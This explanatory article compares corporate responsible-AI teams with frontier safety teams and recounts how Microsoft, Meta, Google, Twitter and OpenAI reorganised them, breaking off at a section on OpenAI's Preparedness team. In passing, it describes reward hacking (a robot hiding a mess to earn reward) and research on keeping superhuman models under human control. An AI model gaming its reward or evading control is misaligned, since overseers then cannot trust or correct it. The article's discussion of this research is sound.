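# How AI developers divide responsible-AI work from frontier safety work

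## What do responsible-AI teams and frontier safety teams do, and why are they separate?

Companies that build large AI models usually have two teams that look for harms their AI could cause. A responsible-AI team looks for harms such as bias, unfair treatment, privacy loss and misuse in the company's AI products, and tries to reduce them. Older names for it include AI ethics and responsible innovation. A frontier safety team works on the company's most capable models, called frontier models. Its members test whether a model could materially help with something like a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, or they research how to keep such models under human control. Much of that research is called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

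Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI have each cut, moved or reorganised at least one responsible-AI or frontier safety team since 2020. Former employees and journalists have often seen these changes as a sign of which risks a company takes seriously. Whether that is fair depends largely on what the staff did. A fairness audit differs from a test for weapons-related ability in most practical respects, including what counts as a pass.

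### A fairness audit

Much fairness work follows the pattern of *Gender Shades* (2018), a study by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research. They tested whether three commercial systems that label a photographed face as male or female did equally well on different kinds of face.

They first had to choose the groups. They classified people by skin type rather than race, because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, and because people within one category can have very different skin tones. They used a six-point scale that dermatologists use, called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker", and combined this with sex to get four groups.

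In the two existing test sets that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a system could fail badly on darker faces and still score well on average. They built a new test set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, of whom 46.4% had darker skin. On this set, the systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The photographs were official portraits with steady lighting and a fixed pose, which may well have made the systems look more accurate than they are.

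*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for a company to check its own product before launch. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, including Gebru, who had moved there from Microsoft, and Margaret Mitchell. Both were out of the company by early 2021, after a public dispute. The paper's running example is a fictional photo-booth company that wants its cameras to take a picture when the customer smiles.

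The auditors begin by asking what the product is for, whom it will affect and which of the company's published principles apply. Next they identify and interview the people who built each part, and list the ways the product could fail. A smile detector, for example, might fail people with autism, or people from cultures where one does not smile for a formal picture. They then collect a "model card", which records how engineers built the model and how it performs for different groups, and a "datasheet", which documents the data in a similar way. The datasheet for CelebA, the set of photographs used to train the detector, would show that 77.8% of the people in it are 45 or younger. After collecting these documents, the auditors test the product with inputs chosen to provoke the failures on their list, and they rank each risk by likelihood and severity. Finally, they and the engineers agree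 on repairs, which for the photo booth include retraining on more varied faces, switching the smile trigger off by default and asking the customer's permission on the screen.

As an invented example of what testing can find, suppose the auditors run the detector on 2,000 photographs of smiling people, 1,600 of them aged 45 or under and 400 older. The detector misses 48 smiles in each group, which is 3% of the younger people and 12% of the older ones. The overall error rate of 4.8% doesn't reveal this nine-point gap. The engineers add photographs of older people to the training data and retrain. The detector now misses 20 of the older smiles (5%) and 56 of the younger ones (3.5%), so it does slightly worse on younger people than before. With 400 older people in the test, the remaining gap of 1.5 points could easily be chance. If the auditors had tested only 40 older people, the original 12%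 would have meant about five missed smiles, too few to conclude much, which is one reason to build a balanced test set.

Numbers like these aren't enough to decide whether to launch. Raji and colleagues ask how close to parity is close enough but don't answer, noting that safety engineers in other industries usually set a tolerable level of risk in advance. Someone also has to decide which errors matter. Their other hypothetical case is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm may break up a family and a miss may leave a child dead, and measurement can't settle how to weigh one against the other. They think the company might stall or cancel the project.

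In the last step, the sign-off, the auditors advise and the company's leadership decides. The paper concedes that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and it treats such audits as one check among several. The procedure is a proposal, so it is good evidence of what Google's ethics researchers thought an audit should be, but weak evidence of how often Google carried one out.

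### A dangerous-capability evaluation

A frontier safety team starts from a person who means harm and asks what a model would add to that person's chances. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the usual order of work. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability.)

Staff first write a threat model, which describes who might do the harm, how, and with what resources. For biology, they might consider someone with a little laboratory training who wants to produce a known pathogen. They can then ask where such people get stuck today and whether a model's advice would get them past that point.

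The company derives a threshold from the threat model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer considers extra safety measures necessary. Work may go ahead below the threshold, but above it only with adequate measures in place. The paper also notes that ability is an imperfect proxy for risk, and that developers use it largely because it is easier to measure. OpenAI has a "High" level for abilities that significantly worsen existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for abilities that could open an unprecedented route to such harm.

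The team then tests the model with questions and practical tasks that correspond to the hard steps in the threat model. Much of the effort goes into elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything the model can do by using careful instructions, suitable software tools and repeated attempts. A weak test is more dangerous here than in most product testing. The developer wants to argue that release is safe because the model is unable to help with those steps, and a low score from a weak test would falsely support that argument.

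When the results reach the threshold, the company can no longer argue that the model is safe because it is unable to cause the harm, and has to rely on safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, restrict access to vetted customers, or better protect the model's files against theft. It can also wait; according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI slowed its next model in early August 2026 because of where its cyber abilities stood relative to the Critical threshold.

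Comparing test results with the threshold takes judgment. A model that answers most laboratory questions correctly may still not enable a novice to succeed at the bench, so somebody has to judge how well the test reflects real laboratory work. Somebody also has to check the threat model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI only 25% for outside validation of its risk models because the company consults external experts but leaves approval to its own Safety Advisory Group. Internal fairness auditors have much the same difficulty, since in both cases employees write the standard and then assess their own company's work against it.

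### The two compared

The best early evidence on who does fairness and ethics work comes from *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019), which draws on interviews with 17 people at established technology companies with sizeable offices in California. Most of them had responsibility for ethics in their job. Most also had strong backgrounds in computer science, while a few had degrees in business or social science and one came from the humanities. The table's corresponding entry for frontier safety teams is inferred from what they test. For example, OpenAI told The Next Web that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI.

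| | Responsible-AI team | Frontier safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Bias, unfair treatment, privacy loss, misuse of products | Severe harm through biological, chemical or cyber attack; loss of human control over a model |
| Disciplines hired from | Mostly computer science, with some social science, business and humanities | Machine-learning research, with specialists in computer security, biology and chemistry |
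| Usual department | No settled one: research, product, legal, policy, or trust and safety | Usually the research organisation that trains the models |
| Whom the work protects | Users, and people about whom a product makes decisions, especially groups that it serves worse | The public at large, including people who never touch the product |
| Measure of success | Smaller gaps between groups; faults repaired before launch | A model that stays below a threshold, or safeguards that hold when testers attack them |

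The rows describe tendencies. Real teams can do both kinds of work, and a team's title is a poor guide to what it does. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes a group of roughly 90 people with "responsibility" in its name, but one of the staff's worries about the move into global affairs was that the group would become less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

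A fairness team can also show its success to a sceptical manager more easily than a frontier safety team can. It can point to an error rate that fell from 12% to 5%. A frontier safety team's best outcome is that no attack happens, and it can never be sure that one would have happened without its work. The difference is one of degree, because fairness staff do preventive work as well. Metcalf and colleagues observe that companies rarely talk about the products they chose not to launch, so some of the most useful ethics work is never made public.

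### Where each came from

Responsible-AI work took its present form between about 2016 and 2019, mainly in response to controversy. Metcalf and colleagues trace the new ethics posts to a series of public scandals over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum, racial bias in facial recognition and in software that predicts whether defendants will skip their trial, and tools for the battlefield and for immigration enforcement. Nearly all the people they interviewed named outside pressure as a main reason their job existed. Engineers inside the companies added to the pressure by claiming a right to refuse projects they objected to. Fairness research gave the new staff ways to address these problems. Gebru's path from measuring bias in commercial systems to writing an audit procedure at Google illustrates how that research entered the companies.

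Companies also had financial and legal reasons for this work. In 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned investors that AI products could raise ethical and legal problems that might hurt its revenue. One interviewee remarked that ethics never earns a company money but can save it a lot. The legal risk was still mostly in the future, because little regulation dealt directly with AI ethics. At Silicon Valley events on the subject, the three researchers routinely heard people describe ethics as a way to prevent regulation.

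The interviewees disagreed about where their work belonged. They named legal affairs, "data for good" programmes, corporate social responsibility, safety, content moderation, policy, research and product design as areas closely related to ethics, and they were unsure whether to report to a technical executive or to someone like the chief executive or the head lawyer. Seventeen interviews in one region cannot show how common this was. Still, a company can easily move a function that could plausibly belong to any of eight departments.

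Frontier safety work began more quietly. In 2016 six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which turned a rather speculative worry about advanced AI into a list of problems researchers could study with existing systems. They asked how to stop a cleaning robot from breaking a vase in its path, or from earning its reward by hiding a mess instead of removing it. They also asked how people can supervise a system when checking its every action is impractical. The paper mentioned fairness, privacy and abuse as related subjects but did not address them. By 2017 DeepMind and OpenAI both had staff working on such questions as supervision and unintended behavior. Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic, with safety research on advanced models as a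 large part of its stated purpose.

Alignment research began without a scandal or a product to prompt it. The early researchers worked on small simulated agents and reported to research managers because their work was research. Dangerous-capability evaluation in the form described above came later, once models were good enough that they might plausibly have such capabilities. As late as June 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* counted three companies with published policies that set capability thresholds.

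So the separation probably came more from these two histories than from a decision. But there was also a practical reason for it, because the teams examine different things. Raji and colleagues point out that the same algorithm can carry drastically different risks depending on whether people use it to find cats or tumours. A fairness auditor therefore needs to know the product, its customers and its setting, and works best close to the people who build products. Someone testing whether a model would help with weapons wants access to the model itself, preferably before any product exists, so it is better for them to work near the people who train it.

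The staff also came from different professional communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Some of that share may only reflect a difference in size between the two communities. If researchers chose co-authors at random, about half of all collaborations would stay within one community when the two were the same size, and about two-thirds when one was four times as large as the other. However, the paper also found that researchers from the two communities are farther apart in the co-author network, which suggests a real divide. The study covers conference papers rather than company departments, but companies recruit from these research communities.

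The practical reason for the separation has weakened now that many of a company's products run on one general-purpose model. If the bias is in the shared model, an auditor who examines only one product, such as the photo booth, starts after the model has been built. Google partly followed this logic in 2024, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving the responsible-AI teams in its research division to DeepMind, closer to where the models are built. It had recently moved other responsibility teams to trust and safety, the department that enforces rules on how people use its services. Owen Larter, who heads frontier policy at DeepMind, also has doubts about the separation. In an interview for Hindustan Times' *AI governance is never a solved problem*, he saw "a little bit of a danger in segmenting different risks" and argued for one general approach to everything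 from child safety to biological weapons. His view is about method and doesn't settle who should report to whom.

### What can happen to a team

Headlines about these teams tend to say that a company "disbanded" or "dissolved" one. Such words can cover several different events, with different consequences for the work:

- A layoff ends the jobs. The staff leave the company and take their knowledge of its systems with them, and their work stops unless a colleague inherits it.
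- A dispersal ends the team but keeps the people, who join various other groups. The tests may carry on much as before, but no single manager is responsible for the whole subject any longer.
- A transfer moves the team whole to another department. The members keep their colleagues and perhaps their tasks, while their reporting line changes, that is, the chain of managers between them and the chief executive or the board.
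- A change of leader replaces the person in charge and leaves the team where it was.
- A change of name may mean nothing at all, or may come with a narrower remit. One can tell only by comparing what the staff did before and after.

DIGITIMES reported that Google's 2026 reorganisation would transfer the team from DeepMind to the global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying and policy work. It also reported that some inside the company feared for the team's independence. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* mentions another worry about access. Evaluators depend on seeing new models early, and a change of department can affect that even when the headcount stays at 90.

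Two of these events often happen together. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that when OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, the company was also merging safety with research under a new vice president. A reader who heard only about the departure would have missed the change in reporting line, which may well matter more.

The hardest case to classify is a dispersal that the company disputes. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that it had not. In both accounts, as The Next Web relays them, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI added that these people all report to one head of safety. If the head of safety has real authority over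 their work, "disbanded" is too strong. If in practice they answer to the managers of the groups where they sit, the team has dispersed, whatever the company calls it. A dispersal is harder for outsiders to detect than layoffs, because they would have to know who sets each person's priorities, and the company can truthfully say that as many people work on safety as before.

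## What happened to the ethics teams at Microsoft, Meta and Google?

Between December 2020 and April 2024, Microsoft, Meta and Google each broke up, moved or regrouped responsible-AI teams, and Twitter laid off a whole team. The three larger companies usually moved people to other departments instead of laying them off, and said their work would continue there.

### Microsoft

Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other jobs in October 2022 and laid off the remaining members in March 2023. The fullest account is *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, which spoke to current and former employees and obtained a recording of the meeting at which a manager explained the October reassignments.

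Microsoft's ethics team was in the part of the company that researches and builds AI services. *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies this as the Cognition group. At its largest, in 2020, the team had roughly 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Microsoft also had an Office of Responsible AI, which survived the cuts.

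The Office writes rules and principles for the whole company, so they have to be general. The Ethics and Society team helped designers work out what those principles meant for a particular product. One former member recalled people reading the Office's principles and saying, "I don't know how this applies." The team would then show them how they applied, or write a rule where none existed. It also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause while they could still change it.

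Bing Image Creator, which uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from written prompts, shows the gap between the two jobs. A designer couldn't work out from a general principle about treating people fairly what should happen when a user types in the name of a living painter. Microsoft's researchers tested such prompts and found that just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. In a 2022 memo, they warned that this could hurt artists financially and damage Microsoft's brand. They also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made.

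They proposed that Microsoft either block prompts that used living artists' names or create a marketplace that offered an artist's work to anyone who searched for the artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo. Both accounts may be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes.

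In the same month, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people. Platformer reported the team's peak size in 2020 but not its size just before the cut, so the team may have started shrinking earlier. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, told the staff that pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high". He said they wanted to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly, and that much of the team would move elsewhere because of that pressure.

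One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying the team had always worried about Microsoft's negative effects on society and that these were significant. He refused because the pressures hadn't changed, but said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear. More of its energy would go into the individual product teams, and the central group would hand them some of its abilities and responsibilities.

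Those who stayed said they were too few to carry out their plans. According to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*, former members also said other teams often ignored their advice. On 6 March 2023, about five months after the reorganisation, the remaining staff learned on a call with Montgomery that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all.

The recording is strong evidence about the first event, because a manager explained the decision to the people it affected and named the executives behind it. The reason for the second, the layoff of the seven-person team, is less certain. Microsoft was laying off 10,000 people at the time, roughly 5% of its workforce according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*, and cuts on that scale would reach many teams whatever their subject. But cutting seven salaries saved very little for a company that had invested $11 billion in OpenAI,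 and former members said that leaders had lost interest in long-term thinking as they tried to ship AI tools faster than their rivals. Both the general cuts and the rush to release AI tools probably played a part.

Microsoft told Platformer that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who are accountable for putting its principles into practice. In a second statement, a spokesperson told Meyer (2023, *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*) that growing investment had sometimes meant "adjusting team structures to be more effective", and that the Office also reviews sensitive uses of AI. Neither statement included a headcount. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that on a visit some years earlier she had found ethical principles embedded across the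 company, but she doubted that this would last without a central team.

### Meta

Meta broke up two teams, fourteen months apart. The first, Responsible Innovation, covered all of the company's products, so AI was only part of its work. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, set it up in 2018 (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). It had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists, who consulted outside privacy experts, academics and users about new products and changes to old ones. In 2021 Stewart wrote a blog post explaining why she was optimistic about the team's work.

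The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded the team. Meta told the newspaper that it remained committed to the team's goals and would find other roles for most of the members, though it could not guarantee everyone a job. Taylor connects the decision to cost-cutting. In July, Meta had reported its first fall in revenue since it went public ten years earlier, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had said that teams would shrink. The timing fits Taylor's explanation, but Meta did not give that reason for disbanding this particular team.

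The second team, Responsible AI, apparently dated from 2019. In November 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta was splitting it up. According to Computing, a British trade publication, Meta said most members would join the generative AI organisation, which builds products such as chatbots and image generators, and keep supporting responsible-AI work across the company. Others would move to AI infrastructure. Meta said the change would bring staff closer to the development of its main products and help the company meet future needs.

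Meta had already laid off some of the team earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Meta's explanation, that it wanted ethics staff closer to engineers, may account for the November moves but not the earlier layoffs. Neither publication gives the team's size, so it is hard to say how much of it remained by November.

Computing wrote that this change looked sensible and compared it to the software development practice of dealing with security early in a project instead of adding it at the end. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst, told TechTarget that ethics staff and engineers could benefit from understanding each other's goals and constraints, but that a company still needs separate risk, legal and compliance oversight. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested that Meta might have wanted a larger contribution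 to revenue, or might have expected that complying with new laws would soon matter more than advice from in-house ethicists.

These are informed guesses. No member of either team describes the break-up in any of these three articles, and there is no recording like the one from Microsoft, so most of the public information about Meta's reasons comes from Meta.

### Google

Google's changes began with a dispute over a research paper. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led its Ethical AI research team. In late 2020 Gebru was about to publish a paper criticising large language models (the kind of system behind today's chatbots), including Google's BERT. Executives asked her to retract it or remove the names of all Google authors.

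According to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, another DeepLearning.AI news item, Gebru asked Google to take certain actions as a condition of her staying. Her managers treated this as an ultimatum and told her they accepted her resignation. Gebru says she never offered to resign and that Google fired her. Members of her team demanded her reinstatement, and more than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of support.

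In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its network. On 18 February it put the Ethical AI team and its other fairness researchers under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering. She was to lead a new centre of expertise in responsible AI, which would coordinate research on fairness and bias across ten teams. Croak would report to Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune. Megan Kacholia, whom employees had criticised over Gebru's exit, would no longer oversee the researchers. Bloomberg's reporters saw the change as an attempt to stabilise the groups after months of chaos. Croak said people in the field were often in conflict over whose definition of fairness or safety to use, and she wanted them to discuss it more diplomatically.

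Google dismissed Mitchell the next day. It had been investigating her for allegedly copying documents about Gebru's departure to a personal computer. According to Tech Brew's *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), she had used an automated script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Dean announced new policies the same day and apologised to staff for how Google had handled Gebru's exit. The Ethical AI team remained, though it had lost both its leaders in under three months.

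A separate group, Responsible Innovation, reviewed Google's projects against the AI Principles, the ethical commitments it published in 2018. The group had no connection with Meta's team of the same name. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* records that Gennai, who had earlier led user research in trust and safety, founded the group. In 2022 Google enlarged it and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity. The group included ProFair, a team that tests products for bias.

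Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* describes a review of Parti and Imagen, two models that make images from text. The reviewers saw that users could produce deepfakes, pornography and harmful stereotypes, so Google blocked all images of people, even in internal tests. Employees who tried the models were disappointed, partly because competing models had no such block. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and checked whether existing software could pick out the photorealistic ones. The software worked well, so Google began to allow people in the images as long as no face looked like a photograph.

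That reduced the danger of deepfakes but did nothing about stereotypes. In preliminary tests, Imagen tended to produce people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting different professions. Google decided not to release it at that stage. In the same year, Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator without the two safeguards its researchers had proposed. Google's reviewers therefore seem to have had more influence, although Google chose which case to publish, and a company can hold back a research model more easily than a product it has already promised to customers. By 2023, Google had also agreed on a way to offer image generation with strict testing and filters, after weighing deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits to small businesses.

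Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind in April 2023, which put its largest model-building effort in one organisation and left its responsible-AI researchers in another. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as the company's latest attempt not to fall behind in the AI race. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told staff that responsible-AI research would stay in Google Research, which would now report to James Manyika, a senior executive who already ran the company's Technology and Society teams.

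Google says in its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) that it more than doubled its ethics reviews that year, to over 500, most of them for generative AI that was going into products. The company was also folding these reviews into its general system for managing business risks, and some product areas had developed their own review processes.

Google then split the Responsible Innovation team. WIRED reported this at the end of January 2024, and several other outlets repeated the story. One of them, *Google Restructures Its Principal AI Ethics Group*, puts the team at about 30 people. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that Gennai left suddenly and that 90% of the team moved to trust and safety, within the global affairs division. Chen (2024), in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*, reports that the other 10% stayed and names Sara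 Tangdall as a second influential member who left that month.

Google said the change put the team at the centre of its trust and safety efforts and that the work would continue. Employees worried because nobody had explained how reviews would now work. The team's authority was already limited. Digital Watch notes that most product teams did not have to consult it, although Gennai urged them to do so early. This seems to conflict with Google's claim in its 2023 update that it reviewed all generative AI projects, though the company may have required reviews for generative AI and left them optional elsewhere.

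Google announced on 18 April 2024 that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research would move to DeepMind after all (the date is from SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup*, 2024). A note to staff from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, confirms the move but gives no headcount. Pichai was also moving Google Research's remaining model-building teams to DeepMind, so the responsible-AI researchers followed the work they studied. Google said the change would make accountability clearer and strengthen the feedback between models, products and users. Pichai also promised standard launch requirements for AI features and more spending on "red teams", whose members attack a system to find its weaknesses.

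The other responsibility teams that had recently gone to trust and safety were probably those of the January split, so Google's reviewers and its responsible-AI researchers ended up in different departments. (The 2026 transfer that DIGITIMES reported takes responsibility staff out of DeepMind.)

### Twitter

Twitter laid off its entire Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team in the mass layoffs that began on 3 November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company in late October. The team's work included studying which posts Twitter's algorithms amplified. Its director, Rumman Chowdhury, had founded a start-up, Parity AI, to help companies audit their models. Twitter hired her and her team two months later, as Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021) recounts. Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen members saying they had lost their jobs, and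 ForkLog quotes a senior manager, Joan Deitchman, confirming that the whole team was gone. Shortly before the layoffs, Chowdhury had said that the team had paused its work ahead of the takeover and that managers had told it not to "rock the boat". In a later interview, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), she complained that people mistook such scientific work for part of a "woke liberal agenda". Twitter was cutting perhaps half its staff at the time, so the layoff alone doesn't prove hostility to ethics research.

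### Did the work continue elsewhere?

The table classes each change by what happened to the people. Sizes are approximate.

| Team | Date | Size | What happened to the people | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI | December 2020 to February 2021 | Not reported | Both leaders left; the others joined a larger group under Croak | Transfer under a new leader |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | 2022 | Not reported | Moved to the Office of Compliance and Integrity | Transfer |
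| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | 24 | Most were to get other roles, with no guarantee for the rest | Dispersal, possibly with some layoffs |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | October 2022 | 30 at its 2020 peak | Most moved elsewhere in Microsoft; seven stayed | Dispersal |
| Twitter, machine-learning ethics | November 2022 | Not reported | All lost their jobs | Layoff |
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | March 2023 | 7 | Microsoft eliminated the team | Layoff |
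| Meta, Responsible AI | 2023 | Not reported | Some lost their jobs; in November most of the others went to generative AI | Layoff, then dispersal |
| Google, Responsible Innovation | January 2024 | 30 | 90% went to trust and safety; the leader left | Transfer of most of the team |
| Google, responsible-AI teams in Research | April 2024 | Not reported | Moved to DeepMind | Transfer |

Microsoft, Meta and Google all said the work would continue. To test that claim, it would help to know who took over each task, how much time they had for it, and whether product managers acted on their findings. The companies published very little of this information.

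Microsoft's record is mixed. The Office of Responsible AI kept writing rules, but the Ethics and Society team lasted only five months after Montgomery said it was not going away. The people who moved into other groups in October 2022 may well have kept doing ethics work, as he said they would, but Microsoft did not say how many did. Some of that work also fit poorly into a single product group. The team had been studying the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into products across the company, and someone who worked only on Bing would have little reason to examine those risks in Word.

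Google provides the most evidence. Its *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, an undated post probably from 2022, reports more than 200 employees with full-time jobs in responsible AI practice. If that is right, the 30 people in Responsible Innovation were at most about 15% of the total, and splitting their team did not move most of the workforce. Nearly all of the 30 also moved together, which makes it more likely that they could continue their work.

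To complete the 500 reviews in a year, thirty people would have to do about 17 each, or one every three weeks, alongside training and other duties. That is feasible if many reviews were brief or if other departments did part of the work. But the total doesn't measure how often a review changed a product. A better test would compare 2023 with 2024 on both the number of reviews and the number of launches that reviewers delayed or altered.

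It also matters which harms the remaining staff examine. Google's responsibility report (2026) focuses in particular on the risks of frontier models and of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A company could keep the same number of people on responsible AI but have them spend less time on bias.

There is little evidence about Meta beyond the company's own assurances. Its plan to put ethics staff among the engineers was reasonable, and people who knew the company's systems did move to the generative AI organisation. But Meta had already cut the team, and the transferred staff would work for the organisation whose products they were supposed to question. Whether they could still object to a launch would depend on their new managers.

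## What happened to the frontier safety teams at OpenAI?

OpenAI broke up its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams between May 2024 and February 2026. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the company still has a fourth team, Preparedness, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president whose job also includes research. Few people seem to have lost their jobs in these reorganisations. Most staff moved to other teams, while several leaders resigned.

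At the end of 2023 OpenAI divided its safety work largely by how far off the danger was. According to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, Safety Systems dealt with misuse of existing models and products, while Superalignment prepared for future models more intelligent than people. Preparedness worked on dangerous abilities in the models OpenAI was about to release. Safety Systems therefore did some of the work that Google or Microsoft would have given to a responsible-AI team.

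| Unit | Purpose | Leaders | Reporting line | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024 | Research on controlling AI systems smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Sutskever was himself chief scientist | Both leaders resigned and OpenAI spread the work among other teams |
| AGI Readiness, until October 2024 | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | Not public | Brundage resigned and the members joined other teams |
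| Mission Alignment, September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoting the company's mission | Joshua Achiam | To the chief executive, at least at first | Its seven members joined other teams |
| Preparedness, from October 2023 | Tests for catastrophic risks | Aleksander Madry, later Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then Dylan Scandinaro | Probably to the head of Safety Systems by 2026 | Disputed |
| Safety Systems, 2023 to the present | Safety of current models, later also alignment and preparedness tests | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke, then Saachi Jain | Since July 2026, to Mia Glaese | Merged with research under one vice president |

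### Superalignment

Leike and Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had four years to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. Developers train today's models partly by having people judge their answers, which stops working once people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. To study a version of this problem with existing models, the team used a weak model, about as capable as GPT-2, to supervise GPT-4 in an experiment published in December 2023. GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its supervisor's level.

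When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that date. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) describes this as 20% of the company's compute, but the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI secured more. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and 400 by the following summer, the promise would cover 20 units, or 5% of the later total. OpenAI also meant to use the promised computing power over four years, so the team could not expect all of it at once.

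Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the team never received close to the 20% of computing power it was promised. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. If their account is right, OpenAI fell short on any reading of the promise, but the promise was too vague to show exactly how far, and the company did not publish figures that would settle it.

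Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its planned four years. Leike explained his resignation publicly, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Leike was in a good position to know what his team received, and Kahn's sources agree with him, although some of them may have been his colleagues. His judgment of the whole company's safety culture is harder to check. He had just lost an argument with the people he was criticising, and he joined a competitor, Anthropic, later that month. I would not dismiss his judgment for that reason, since people rarely resign over a company's priorities unless they disagree with them.

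### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

AGI Readiness advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world could cope with AI that had roughly the breadth of human abilities. Brundage resigned in October 2024 and wrote in a farewell post that no leading developer, including OpenAI, was ready, and that the world wasn't ready either. He added that he was working with Achiam to hand some of his projects to Mission Alignment. OpenAI moved the team's economic researchers under the company's chief economist and distributed the other members among other teams.

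Mission Alignment was then a month old. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced Achiam's appointment on 25 September 2024, in a note that said Achiam would report directly to him. On the same day Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said she was leaving. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In early 2026 OpenAI moved the team's seven members to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist".

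Mission Alignment looks more like a successor to AGI Readiness than to Superalignment, since some of Brundage's projects went to Achiam. The "alignment" in its name seems to refer to the company and its mission, whereas Superalignment studied whether a model does what people intend. The name can also suggest an alignment research team, and other outlets have treated it as one. TNW calls it Superalignment's successor, and Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) counts Achiam among the year's senior safety and alignment departures. Breaking up Mission Alignment removed a small team with a direct line to the chief executive, which may have mattered a good deal, but it probably didn't end much technical research.

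The confusion also affects how many safety teams OpenAI appears to have closed. In August 2026 The Next Web counted three: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness. Its July article had included Mission Alignment. Achiam announced in July that he was leaving after nearly nine years. He gave no single reason, and said he now thought it was possible to pursue the mission from outside a company like OpenAI.

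### Preparedness and its leaders

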